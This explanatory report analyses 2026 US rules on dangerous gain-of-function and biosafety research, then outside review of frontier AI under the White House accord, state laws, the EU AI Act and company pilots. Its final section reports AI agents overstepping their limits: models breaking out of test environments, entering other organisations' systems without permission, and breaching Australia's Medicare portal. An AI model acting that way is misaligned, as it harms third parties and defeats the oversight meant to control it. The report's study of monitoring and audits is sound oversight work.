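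The new rules were due by 2 September 2025, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, and arrived more than ten months late. The delay worried people who wanted tighter control. Sean Kaufman, who runs a biosafety consultancy, complained that "nobody seems to be talking about it with urgency".

### What the ban covers

Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it passes a test with two parts. It must seek, achieve or carry a "substantial risk" of at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

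- more harmful effects from a microbe or toxin, which includes the creation of "mirror" organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
- disruption of immunity or of a vaccine's effect
- resistance to useful drugs or other treatments, or an ability to escape detection
- greater stability, transmissibility or ability to spread
- a change in the hosts or tissues that the microbe can infect
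- greater susceptibility in a human, animal or plant population
- the re-creation of an eradicated or extinct microbe

The 2017 framework applied only to microbes that might cause a pandemic. The new policy has no such limit and no list of pathogens. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defended the ban by saying some categories of research are "too risky to pursue".

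Work that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes, with serious consequences, is classified separately as potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may fund it after a new federal panel, the independent third-party review body, has considered whether it is in fact the banned kind.

The boundary between the two categories therefore depends on how likely the bad outcome is. The policy defines "has the potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgement of relevant experts, the same test as in the 2024 policy, but doesn't define "substantial risk". An experiment with a 30% chance of making a dangerous virus more transmissible would need a review, but the policy leaves unclear whether it would also be illegal to fund.

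The rules also confusingly define the scientist's plan for reducing the risk as "not a plan on how to allow for the performance of" research in either category, even though agencies may fund research in one of them. The drafters probably meant that scientists should redesign an experiment until the banned outcome is no longer a serious possibility.

### One proposal, step by step

The policy, which ASPR publishes, sends a proposal through these steps:

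1. Before applying for federal money, the scientist decides whether the project fits either category and signs an attestation, a written statement of the answer.
2. If the project might fit, the scientist and the university's institutional review entity write an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
3. The university attests that it has evaluated the proposal and that the scientist's answer is correct. A designated official certifies the application as accurate, under penalty of law.
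4. The funding agency reviews the attestations and looks for risky projects that the scientist and the university missed.
5. If the agency is considering a project in the "potential" category, the scientist and the review entity write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The agency passes both to the federal review body.
6. The review body makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. Its procedures must allow a 30-day review for some emergencies and national security projects.
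7. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the university's review entity checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

A scientist whose work unexpectedly starts to look like the banned kind must stop and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. This applies even if the project never went to the federal body. EcoHealth Alliance's grant had a similar condition, but without a clear deadline.

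The rules are much lighter for experiments without federal money. A university that receives federal life science funds must evaluate all its research in this field, whoever pays for it, and report any project in either category to its main federal funder once a year. If Boston University had judged that its hybrid coronavirus fell into one of these categories, it would have had to tell the government, possibly months after the experiment, but it would not have needed federal approval for the work. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar reviews, and the White House concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research would take a new law.

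The ban also does not cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design new microbes, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A proposal to make a microbe designed this way is covered. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

### How independent the review body is

The new body should be more open than the HHS panel it replaces, which kept its members' names secret. It must provide the names of its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly every year on its recommendations. The policy does not specify who receives the names, but ASPR describes the body as "public-facing", so they are presumably meant to be published.

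But the body is less independent than the label "independent third-party" suggests. The agencies that fund the research will create it, and government officials can sit on it. The policy sets no fixed terms and gives members no protection from dismissal. In Boston, by contrast, the head of the health commission can remove members of the city's biosafety committee only for cause. Sharing one body among all the agencies helps, because each funder should find it harder to control than a panel of its own.

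The body can only make recommendations, but agencies may follow them anyway. NIH's infectious disease institute followed the old panel's non-binding advice in the two cases GAO checked, and an agency that funded a project after the body had called it dangerous gain-of-function would risk breaking the ban. However, the public report has to cover only the recommendations. The agencies' own reports on the reviewed projects go to White House officials, so the public might not learn that an agency had ignored advice to change an experiment.

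I worry more about the evidence the body sees. The main document is the risk assessment, which the local review entity writes with the scientist who wants to do the work. The entity needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the research under review. The rules encourage including community members but don't require it, so all five could be the scientist's colleagues. A biosafety committee, by contrast, must include at least two outsiders.

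The scientist has to be involved, since nobody else knows the experiment as well. The federal body can also ask for more information, and the security agencies can share what they know. But the policy does not require anyone outside the university to write a second assessment. The arrangement is not entirely new, because NIH had already told institutions with research covered by the 2024 policy to have a review entity.

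### Auditing the scientists who say no

A negative attestation is a scientist's statement that a project does not fall under the rules. The federal body "may randomly review and audit up to 25%" of these statements each year. This power addresses one of the largest gaps in the old system, which had no routine outside check on proposals that never reached the panel.

The chance of catching a false statement in a given year is the share of statements audited times the share of false ones that an audit exposes. If the body audits the full 25% and audits expose half of the false statements they check, the chance is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Nobody knows how good the audits will be, so the table also shows the result if they expose nine in ten.

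| Share of negative attestations audited | Chance of catching a false one if audits expose half | If audits expose 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the maximum) | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The 25% is a maximum, and there is no minimum. If agencies receive 40,000 negative attestations a year, the body auditing a quarter of them would have to examine 10,000 proposals while also reviewing each flagged project in about 90 days. The lower rows are probably more realistic.

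The policy is also somewhat unclear about which attestations the body can choose to audit. The audit power covers "all negative attestations", but elsewhere the policy tells agencies to send the body the attestations on "potential" and risky international proposals. If agencies send only those, the audit will miss projects that nobody has flagged, where it is most needed. The agencies could easily settle this with guidance.

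Severe penalties can partly make up for a low chance of discovery. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules may lose current federal funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life science funding for up to five years. For a laboratory that receives $1 million a year, a five-year ban would cost $5 million. With a 12.5% chance of discovery, the expected cost of a false statement is $625,000. If the body audits only 1% of statements, the expected cost falls to $25,000.

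Recipients must also accept that compliance with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who obtained its money by fraud. The act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. A laboratory worker who knows that an attestation is false would therefore have a financial reason to report it, which could raise the chance of discovery well above the figures in the table.

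All of these penalties are discretionary, and NIH has rarely cut off funding over biosafety. The penalties also deter deliberate lies best. A scientist who thinks a project is harmless will sign the statement whatever the penalty. One who is unsure has good reason to declare the project, since a 90-day wait is much better than a five-year ban. Declaring a harmless project is safer than failing to declare a dangerous one, but it could fill the federal body's schedule with harmless research.

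The policy also allows penalties for "failure to recognize and report unanticipated" dangerous research. A scientist who notices a worrying result late might therefore hesitate to report it.

Random audits would be valuable even if they deterred nobody, because they can be used to estimate how much research escapes referral. Suppose the body audits 1,000 of the 40,000 statements and finds four that are wrong. If audits expose half of the errors, the best estimate is that 0.8% of all the statements are wrong, or 320 projects. With only four errors found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 820, but even that range would be better than having no estimate, as is the case now. The policy does not require the body to publish what its audits find.

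### Objections from both sides

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has long argued for stricter control of risky pathogen research. He nonetheless thinks the ways of carrying out this policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy doesn't define "substantial risk", which supports his view. A lenient agency could take the term to mean that the dangerous result is more likely than not, while a strict one could apply it to almost any change in a virus.

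Reason (2025) reported that critics had long said the policies of the past three administrations did not restrict the most dangerous experiments. A ban could fail in the same way if the people who decide whether it applies read it narrowly.

Other scientists fear the opposite. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the same reporter she thought the government meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology said shutting down such broad categories of work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training instead of banning research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported similar fears among infectious disease and biosafety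 experts.

Segal's alternative would make accidents less likely, but it would do little about the misuse of published results. Gronvall's claim about the government's motives is hard to test, and ASPR denies any intention to impede basic or applied research. The worry that the rules are too broad has better support. The policy largely kept the wording of the 2025 order, which experts called vague and overly broad when the order came out, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

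The suspended tuberculosis projects show how much research broad wording can halt. Huxiu points out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that the government also halted some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. Studies of drug resistance could easily match one of the seven outcomes. But the second part of the test requires serious harm to society, and the policy's example is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Reviewers who apply that requirement carefully should be able to clear many of these projects.

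In another footnote, the policy tells reviewers to weigh the value of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, but it does not explain how. Two reviewers could therefore agree about how dangerous an experiment is and still disagree about whether it is banned.

### NIH's draft biosafety policy

The July policy is about whether the government should fund an experiment. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains the August draft, is about whether a laboratory can do its work safely. The main changes, based on the draft and on a comparison by NIH (2026), are these:

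| | Current Guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA | Also unaltered microbes that cause human disease, toxins and prions; no longer genetically modified plants |
| Institution's commitment | Register a committee and update the details every year | Give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH must approve, for up to four years |
| Lower-risk projects | No approval by one member on the committee's behalf | One member or a small group can approve several classes of work |
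| Minutes | Posted online for meetings since June 2025 | Posted for at least five years, on a required template |
| Accidents at BSL-3 and BSL-4 | Immediate report of an actual or potential exposure; 30 days for other significant accidents | Report of any incident within 24 hours, then a full report within 30 days |
| Public access to accident reports | On request | Posted online, with NIH's final response |
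| Near misses | No confidential national channel | Voluntary, confidential reports to a national centre |

The wider scope would bring in laboratories that study dangerous natural microbes without altering their genes. The rules would apply to all biomedical laboratory research at an institution with any NIH funding, even if somebody else pays for the project. A company with no NIH money could still ignore them.

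To free up time for the extra work, the draft would let committees delegate the review of some less risky projects. This is sensible if the committee spends the saved time on harder cases. The full committee would still hear about every delegated approval at its next meeting, but one colleague can be easier to persuade than a whole committee. The projects that could be delegated include work with unaltered Risk Group 2 microbes, which can make people ill, though rarely seriously.

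The draft keeps NIH in charge of decisions to lower containment, like the one the Madison committee got wrong over Ebola. A committee that wanted to do this for a microbe in Risk Group 3 or 4 would need NIH's permission the first time. NIH would then publish its answer, so other committees would not have to learn the rule by chance.

The draft's requirements for minutes mostly build on the 2025 rule that institutions must post them online. The draft adds a standard format, and committees would have to approve the minutes by their next meeting and post them straight afterwards. Under the 2025 rule, NIH also posts the membership of all active committees, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, an online tracker of research rules.

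Outsiders might lose one useful source of information, because institutions would post their own membership lists instead of sending NIH annual updates. NIH's central register shows, for example, that one clinic has committees run by three different firms, which would be harder to notice by searching hundreds of separate websites.

The public accident reports are a bigger change, since outsiders have so far had to request such records. NIH's draft form requires the microbe's full name, a description of the strain, the root cause of the accident and the corrective action. Institutions could not black out information that is already widely available, such as the names of microbes in public grant records. They could still withhold trade secrets and details that would directly compromise security, so a university might try to hide an unpublished change to a virus, as UNC Chapel Hill did.

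The new reporting rule would also have settled much of the argument over the loose air hose in Wisconsin. Under the draft, any incident at BSL-3 must be reported within 24 hours, including some equipment failures in which the backup worked. The public might still have to wait to see the report, because the 30-day deadline for posting it starts only when NIH sends its final response, and NIH has no fixed deadline for sending one.

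None of this helps if an institution hides an accident, as Texas A&M did. The draft would require safety officers to inspect laboratories periodically and NIH to approve each institution's written assurance. But NIH's list of its own duties includes no inspections or random audits. NIH would still rely on what institutions tell it, though more of the paperwork would be public.

### Confidential reports of near misses

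Under the draft, institutions could confidentially report near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), secondary failures and procedural problems to a new National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center. The centre would remove identifying details and study the data for ways to make laboratories safer. NIH could not use these voluntary reports for enforcement or funding decisions if the incident caused no laboratory infection and no release into the environment.

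Federal advisers had recommended a similar aviation-style system, but Haines and Gronvall found that nobody had built one. The exception for infections and releases is reasonable because, without it, an institution could report a serious accident in confidence and then claim protection from any penalty.

An infection may not become apparent for weeks, as happened at Texas A&M. Because of the exception, an institution that reported such an event on the day it happened could not know whether the promised protection would last.

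The protection also would not cover many near misses at BSL-3 and BSL-4. These would fall under the compulsory rule, so the institution would have to report them to NIH within a day and later post them under its own name. The confidential channel would therefore mainly receive reports of events at lower-risk laboratories and minor problems at higher-risk ones. This is a drawback because lessons from the most dangerous laboratories are the most valuable, but the public also has the strongest claim to know about accidents there.

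The draft also invites reports from institutions, not from individual workers, but an institution can pass on only the near misses its staff are willing to report. A promise to protect her university's funding would probably not have led the student in St. Louis to report her needle injury sooner.

### Progress by December 2026

The July policy set deadlines counted from 20 July:

| Deadline | What was due | Position in early December |
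|---|---|---|
| 90 days (18 October) | The federal review body | No apparent announcement that it exists |
| 120 days (17 November) | Agencies' guidance to research institutions | NIH's guidance still awaited in late November |
| 180 days (16 January 2027) | Local review entities, designated officials, staff training and new grant terms | Not yet due |

A week after the November deadline, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes and advised researchers to keep watching for guidance. The policy is inconsistent about the date. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, while another gives departments 180 days to issue their implementation guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers to expect the guidance within 120 days.

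The delay prolongs the suspension of projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous, because NIH will not lift it until both the guidance and the review body exist. Some of these projects have been on hold since the summer of 2025. If the tuberculosis projects are as harmless as their defenders believe, they are losing time because there is no panel to clear them. Nobody can audit negative attestations until the review body exists, either.

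Universities have their own deadline in January and may have little time to read the guidance before then. The policy is also unclear about which of them must act. One passage requires a review entity only at institutions that propose or support potentially dangerous research, while another requires one at any institution with federal life science funding. Cobb (2026) adopts the broader reading in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for a federation of biology societies. Under that reading, a small college with one federal grant for harmless biology research would need five qualified reviewers.

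NIH's draft is further from taking effect. The comment period closed on 19 October, and NIH was still considering the draft in late November. The final version would apply six months after publication, so the new accident reports and the near-miss centre cannot be expected before mid-2027. Until then, biosafety committees still work under the existing Guidelines.

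## External review of frontier AI in late 2026

Under the NIH Guidelines, a scientist needs a committee's approval before altering a disease-causing microbe. No American law requires a frontier AI developer to get outside safety approval before training a model, letting its staff use it or releasing it. Outsiders examine some of these decisions, mostly at the developer's invitation. The European Union's regulators have stronger powers, but mainly over models offered in Europe.

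| Decision | Outside reviewer | What it may see | Who chooses and pays | Power to stop it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Auditor promised under the White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | The company | None | Not settled |
| Training | EU AI Office | Notice of a very large model, and the company's safety framework | The EU | No approval needed to start | A summary at most |
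| Internal use | California's emergency services office | Summaries of the company's own risk assessments | The state | None | Nothing from the summaries |
| Internal use at OpenAI | Four organisations in a pilot | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring | OpenAI chose them | Their role is to evaluate | Findings, subject to disclosure periods |
| Release in the US | Federal testing institute | An early version of the model | The government, if the company volunteers | None | No general duty to publish |
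| Release in the EU | EU AI Office | A full report on the model, and the model itself on demand | The EU | Can demand restriction or recall, backed by fines | A summary at most |
| Release anywhere | Evaluators the company invites | Whatever the company shares | The company chooses, and some evaluators refuse payment | None | Often a report |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The two-page accord describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

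1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above.

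The accord creates no legal duty, though its text allows that governments may eventually want to turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord.

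The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published five commitments, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. None of the commitments includes a deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

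The sequence is a little odd because each company will hire an auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply, and its board could review compliance before the standards exist. An early start might be useful if the auditor helps improve the standards, but the auditor would then be judging rules it had helped write.

The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses the company's controls, but under the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Checking whether a company follows its procedures takes different skills from testing what a model can do, and few organisations are likely to be good at both. The published commitments let the company choose the auditor and do not require the auditor's findings to be published.

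### Legal duties in California, New York and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

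A company could therefore comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. They can redact trade secrets and security details from their public documents, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the originals for five years.

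A violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with the full set of duties. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. This protection may matter more than the fine, because the state has no routine way to find out what a summary omits. The law exempts the summaries and incident reports from public records requests.

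In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be wrong, so the law first makes companies disclose evidence and gives government bodies a way to check it. They say California still needs to strengthen the institutions that would do the checking. Independent expertise is scarce. For example, since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the state office that receives the companies' reports, another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

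New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, and fines can reach $3 million for a repeat violation.

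The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

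Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter comes closer than anything else in the three jurisdictions to requiring that outsiders test a model. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators examine each new model with systemic risk, and to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on it around the time of release.

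A company can skip the external evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The first exception could let a risky model through, because the developer makes the initial case that its new model is similar enough. The AI Office can challenge that case, but only if it notices the weakness. The second exception could realistically apply, because few evaluators exist.

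OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company's existing practices meet both California's law and the European code. A separate internal framework also covers practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

### Training: review inside the company

Most of what companies call review of a training run is internal. On 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal document as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

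OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", reasoning that models gain new and complex abilities at each level of capability, so their safety is hard to argue as rigorously as an aircraft's. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

OpenAI published them during a pause. It had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the rules that now apply. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

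These stages correspond closely to the three decisions an outside reviewer would want to examine. The division of authority is less reassuring. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Only models that reach "Critical", the framework's highest danger level, must have safeguards during development as well as at release.

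An advisory group of this kind also differs from internal audit. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett explains the three lines into which companies usually divide risk management. The people who build a product manage its risks, risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works. The auditors report directly to the board, so managers cannot filter bad news. Schuett argues that an internal audit team at an AI company could find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

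The argument is based on experience in other industries, since there was no record of internal audit at AI developers to study. Schuett also accepts that the auditors could miss things. But the case for giving them a direct line to the board is strong, and the accord's fourth layer would do that. Internal auditors are still employees, so even a good team would not count as external review.

Outsiders see little of the decision to train. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, so the notice may be due before training ends. The code adds risk assessments at points during development. Neither the Act nor the code requires a developer to get permission to start or continue a training run. OpenAI itself decided to begin and to end its September pause.

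### Internal use: four assessors at OpenAI

European law has limited reach before a model's release because its duties mainly apply once a developer places the model on the market. The main legal source of information about this stage is the regular summaries that developers themselves write under California law.

OpenAI began to give outsiders more access on 16 November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four organisations will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The four are Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive their users or developers; METR, which measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own; Transluce, which builds tools to study how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

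The protocol provides for assessors to work in a secure environment on site and talk with employees. They can then ask engineers about tests that the finished safety report leaves out, rather than having to trust the company's choice of evidence. The protocol also has procedures for disputes, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, and it covers when assessors may publish.

A field this small needs rules on conflicts of interest. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, invested in Goodfire in 2025. That might make Goodfire harder on OpenAI than a neutral assessor, or it might have no effect, but readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the investment.

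OpenAI chose the pilot's four organisations and can decide whether there will be a second phase. Like a commercial biosafety committee, an assessor may want to be invited back. METR has accepted free access to models but has generally declined payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes only part of this pressure.

OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Outside assessors could usefully check how often that monitoring misses something, for example by planting test cases whose answers the monitoring team does not know.

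### Release: testing by governments

Governments test models mostly at the last stage. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since 2024, when it had another name. Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to share early versions of their models so that CAISI could assess the models' capabilities and security before release (giga.law, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

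An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a broader framework under which federal officials can examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers do not have to take part, according to Newsday (2026). PPC Land (2026) compares the order with a Biden administration requirement that Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025.

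The details of the framework were confidential. In September a group of advocates asked the president to release them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, since describing how a model could help an attacker might itself help an attacker. These reasons are much weaker for the rules of the process, such as who does the testing and what happens if they find a serious problem. Unless those rules are public, people cannot tell whether a model that went through the framework passed any test.

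Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before and after release. It too relies on agreements with developers and cannot block a release. Such testing can be useful. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

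These findings were real, but the two American ones came from tests of a product that customers could already use. CAISI's early access had helped its staff understand how the system worked. The example supports continued testing after release at least as much as testing before it. The account is also OpenAI's own, and a company is more likely to publicise a flaw it fixed in a day than one it left unfixed.

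External reviewers sometimes get access to a model only after its launch. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June 2026 that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic to examine Mythos, a model launched that April. The Commission had to negotiate because it could not yet enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Since August it has been able to demand access.

### One outside review, from draft to release

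Independent evaluators have also reviewed companies' arguments that a model is safe. One well-documented case is gpt-oss, two models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. To learn how dangerous the larger model could become if somebody retrained it for harm, OpenAI first made a more dangerous version itself. It tested this version on biology and cybersecurity and concluded that the model stayed below the company's "High" danger level.

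Before release, OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. According to the gpt-oss model card, which OpenAI published with the models, the reviewers received an early draft, further details of the training data and methods, and a one-hour question session. OpenAI did not publish those further details, presumably because they could help someone repeat the exercise. The reviewers could criticise the reasoning and ask for more tests, but they did not repeat the experiment themselves.

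They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The split by urgency is more informative:

| Reviewers' label | Recommendations | Acted on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Other | 10 | 2 | 20% |

Some changes were clarifications, such as a better description of the kind of attacker OpenAI had in mind, and others were new analyses. The reviewers and OpenAI also had substantive disagreements. The reviewers doubted that one test of biological troubleshooting was good enough to help decide the danger level. OpenAI accepted that the test had limits but kept it because it had few alternatives.

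The review improved the evidence, but nothing published suggests that it changed the decision. That may be because the decision was right. Counting recommendations does not settle the question, since three urgent ones that OpenAI declined could be more important than the nine it accepted. The case is unusually useful because OpenAI listed recommendations it had rejected and gave its reasons, so outsiders could judge them. METR later published its own summary.

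Anthropic tried something closer to a full safety case in October 2025, with a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work or oversight. It published the report with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. The report covered Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, so the review could not have delayed the release. Anthropic acknowledged that the exercise was practice for later models. In February 2026 the company revised its safety policy to provide for regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, public comments from outside reviewers who see the reports with few or no redactions.

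External reviewers vary in how freely they can comment. When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave it access to the model before release and answered a list of questions about the model's training. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR was right to mention this condition, because readers could not have known whether the staff had removed anything other than trade secrets.

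### Proposals for audits and levels of assurance

These reviews differ so much in access and independence that the word "audited" tells a reader very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale to fix this. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads an institute that promotes such audits but does not plan to sell them. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels:

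- **Level 1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems, roughly the best of existing practice. The auditor has limited access and relies heavily on what the company provides.
- **Level 2** looks at the company more broadly, with more access to private information and less reliance on its word.
- **Level 3** adds much deeper access and more continuous checking.
- **Level 4** is meant to hold up even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor. Governments might want this level to verify an international agreement.

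Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The upper two levels need methods that do not fully exist yet. A scale like this would let a customer or regulator ask how much assurance an audit provides, not just whether one took place.

The White House accord does not specify a level. A company could meet its commitment to hire an auditor by 31 December by hiring one to read documents for two weeks or one to work inside the company for a year. OpenAI's embedded assessors have some of the access that level 2 requires, but each organisation in the pilot examines its own specialism, so the pilot is not an audit of the whole company.

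Other proposals concern who should carry out the reviews. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment.

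FINRA is a private organisation funded by the American brokerage firms it regulates, which sounds like the conflict of interest that critics of company-paid auditors worry about. The law limits this problem by requiring most brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so they can't switch to a more lenient regulator. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, also supervises FINRA. An AI body with voluntary membership and no supervisor would have the same funding model without either protection.

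OpenAI has also asked for a larger government role. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. This is a welcome position from a company whose models would be tested, though it leaves open whether a failed evaluation should block a release.

All of these proposals depend on tests that work. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A level 2 audit would give the auditor better access to the company's evidence, but if the best available test cannot detect a dangerous ability, the auditor will still miss it. The levels measure how far a reader can trust the audit, which is only loosely related to how safe the model is.

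### Incidents that companies disclosed

The public record of failures in 2026 comes largely from the companies themselves. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI says it had reduced the models' safeguards to test their abilities fully, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed an incident in testing.

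By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). As with laboratory accidents, OpenAI's higher count does not show that its models are more dangerous than Anthropic's, because the companies run different numbers of agents and may count different things.

Several of the most serious of these incidents happened during testing, before any release decision. A government institute that receives a model a month before launch would be too late to prevent them, and might not learn about them unless the developer chose to mention them.

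Governments can also learn of incidents late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, two to four months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Such a delay can come from both slow detection and slow reporting. A legal deadline shortens only the reporting delay, because it runs from when the company learns of the incident.

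The new laws might not have helped much anyway:

| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |
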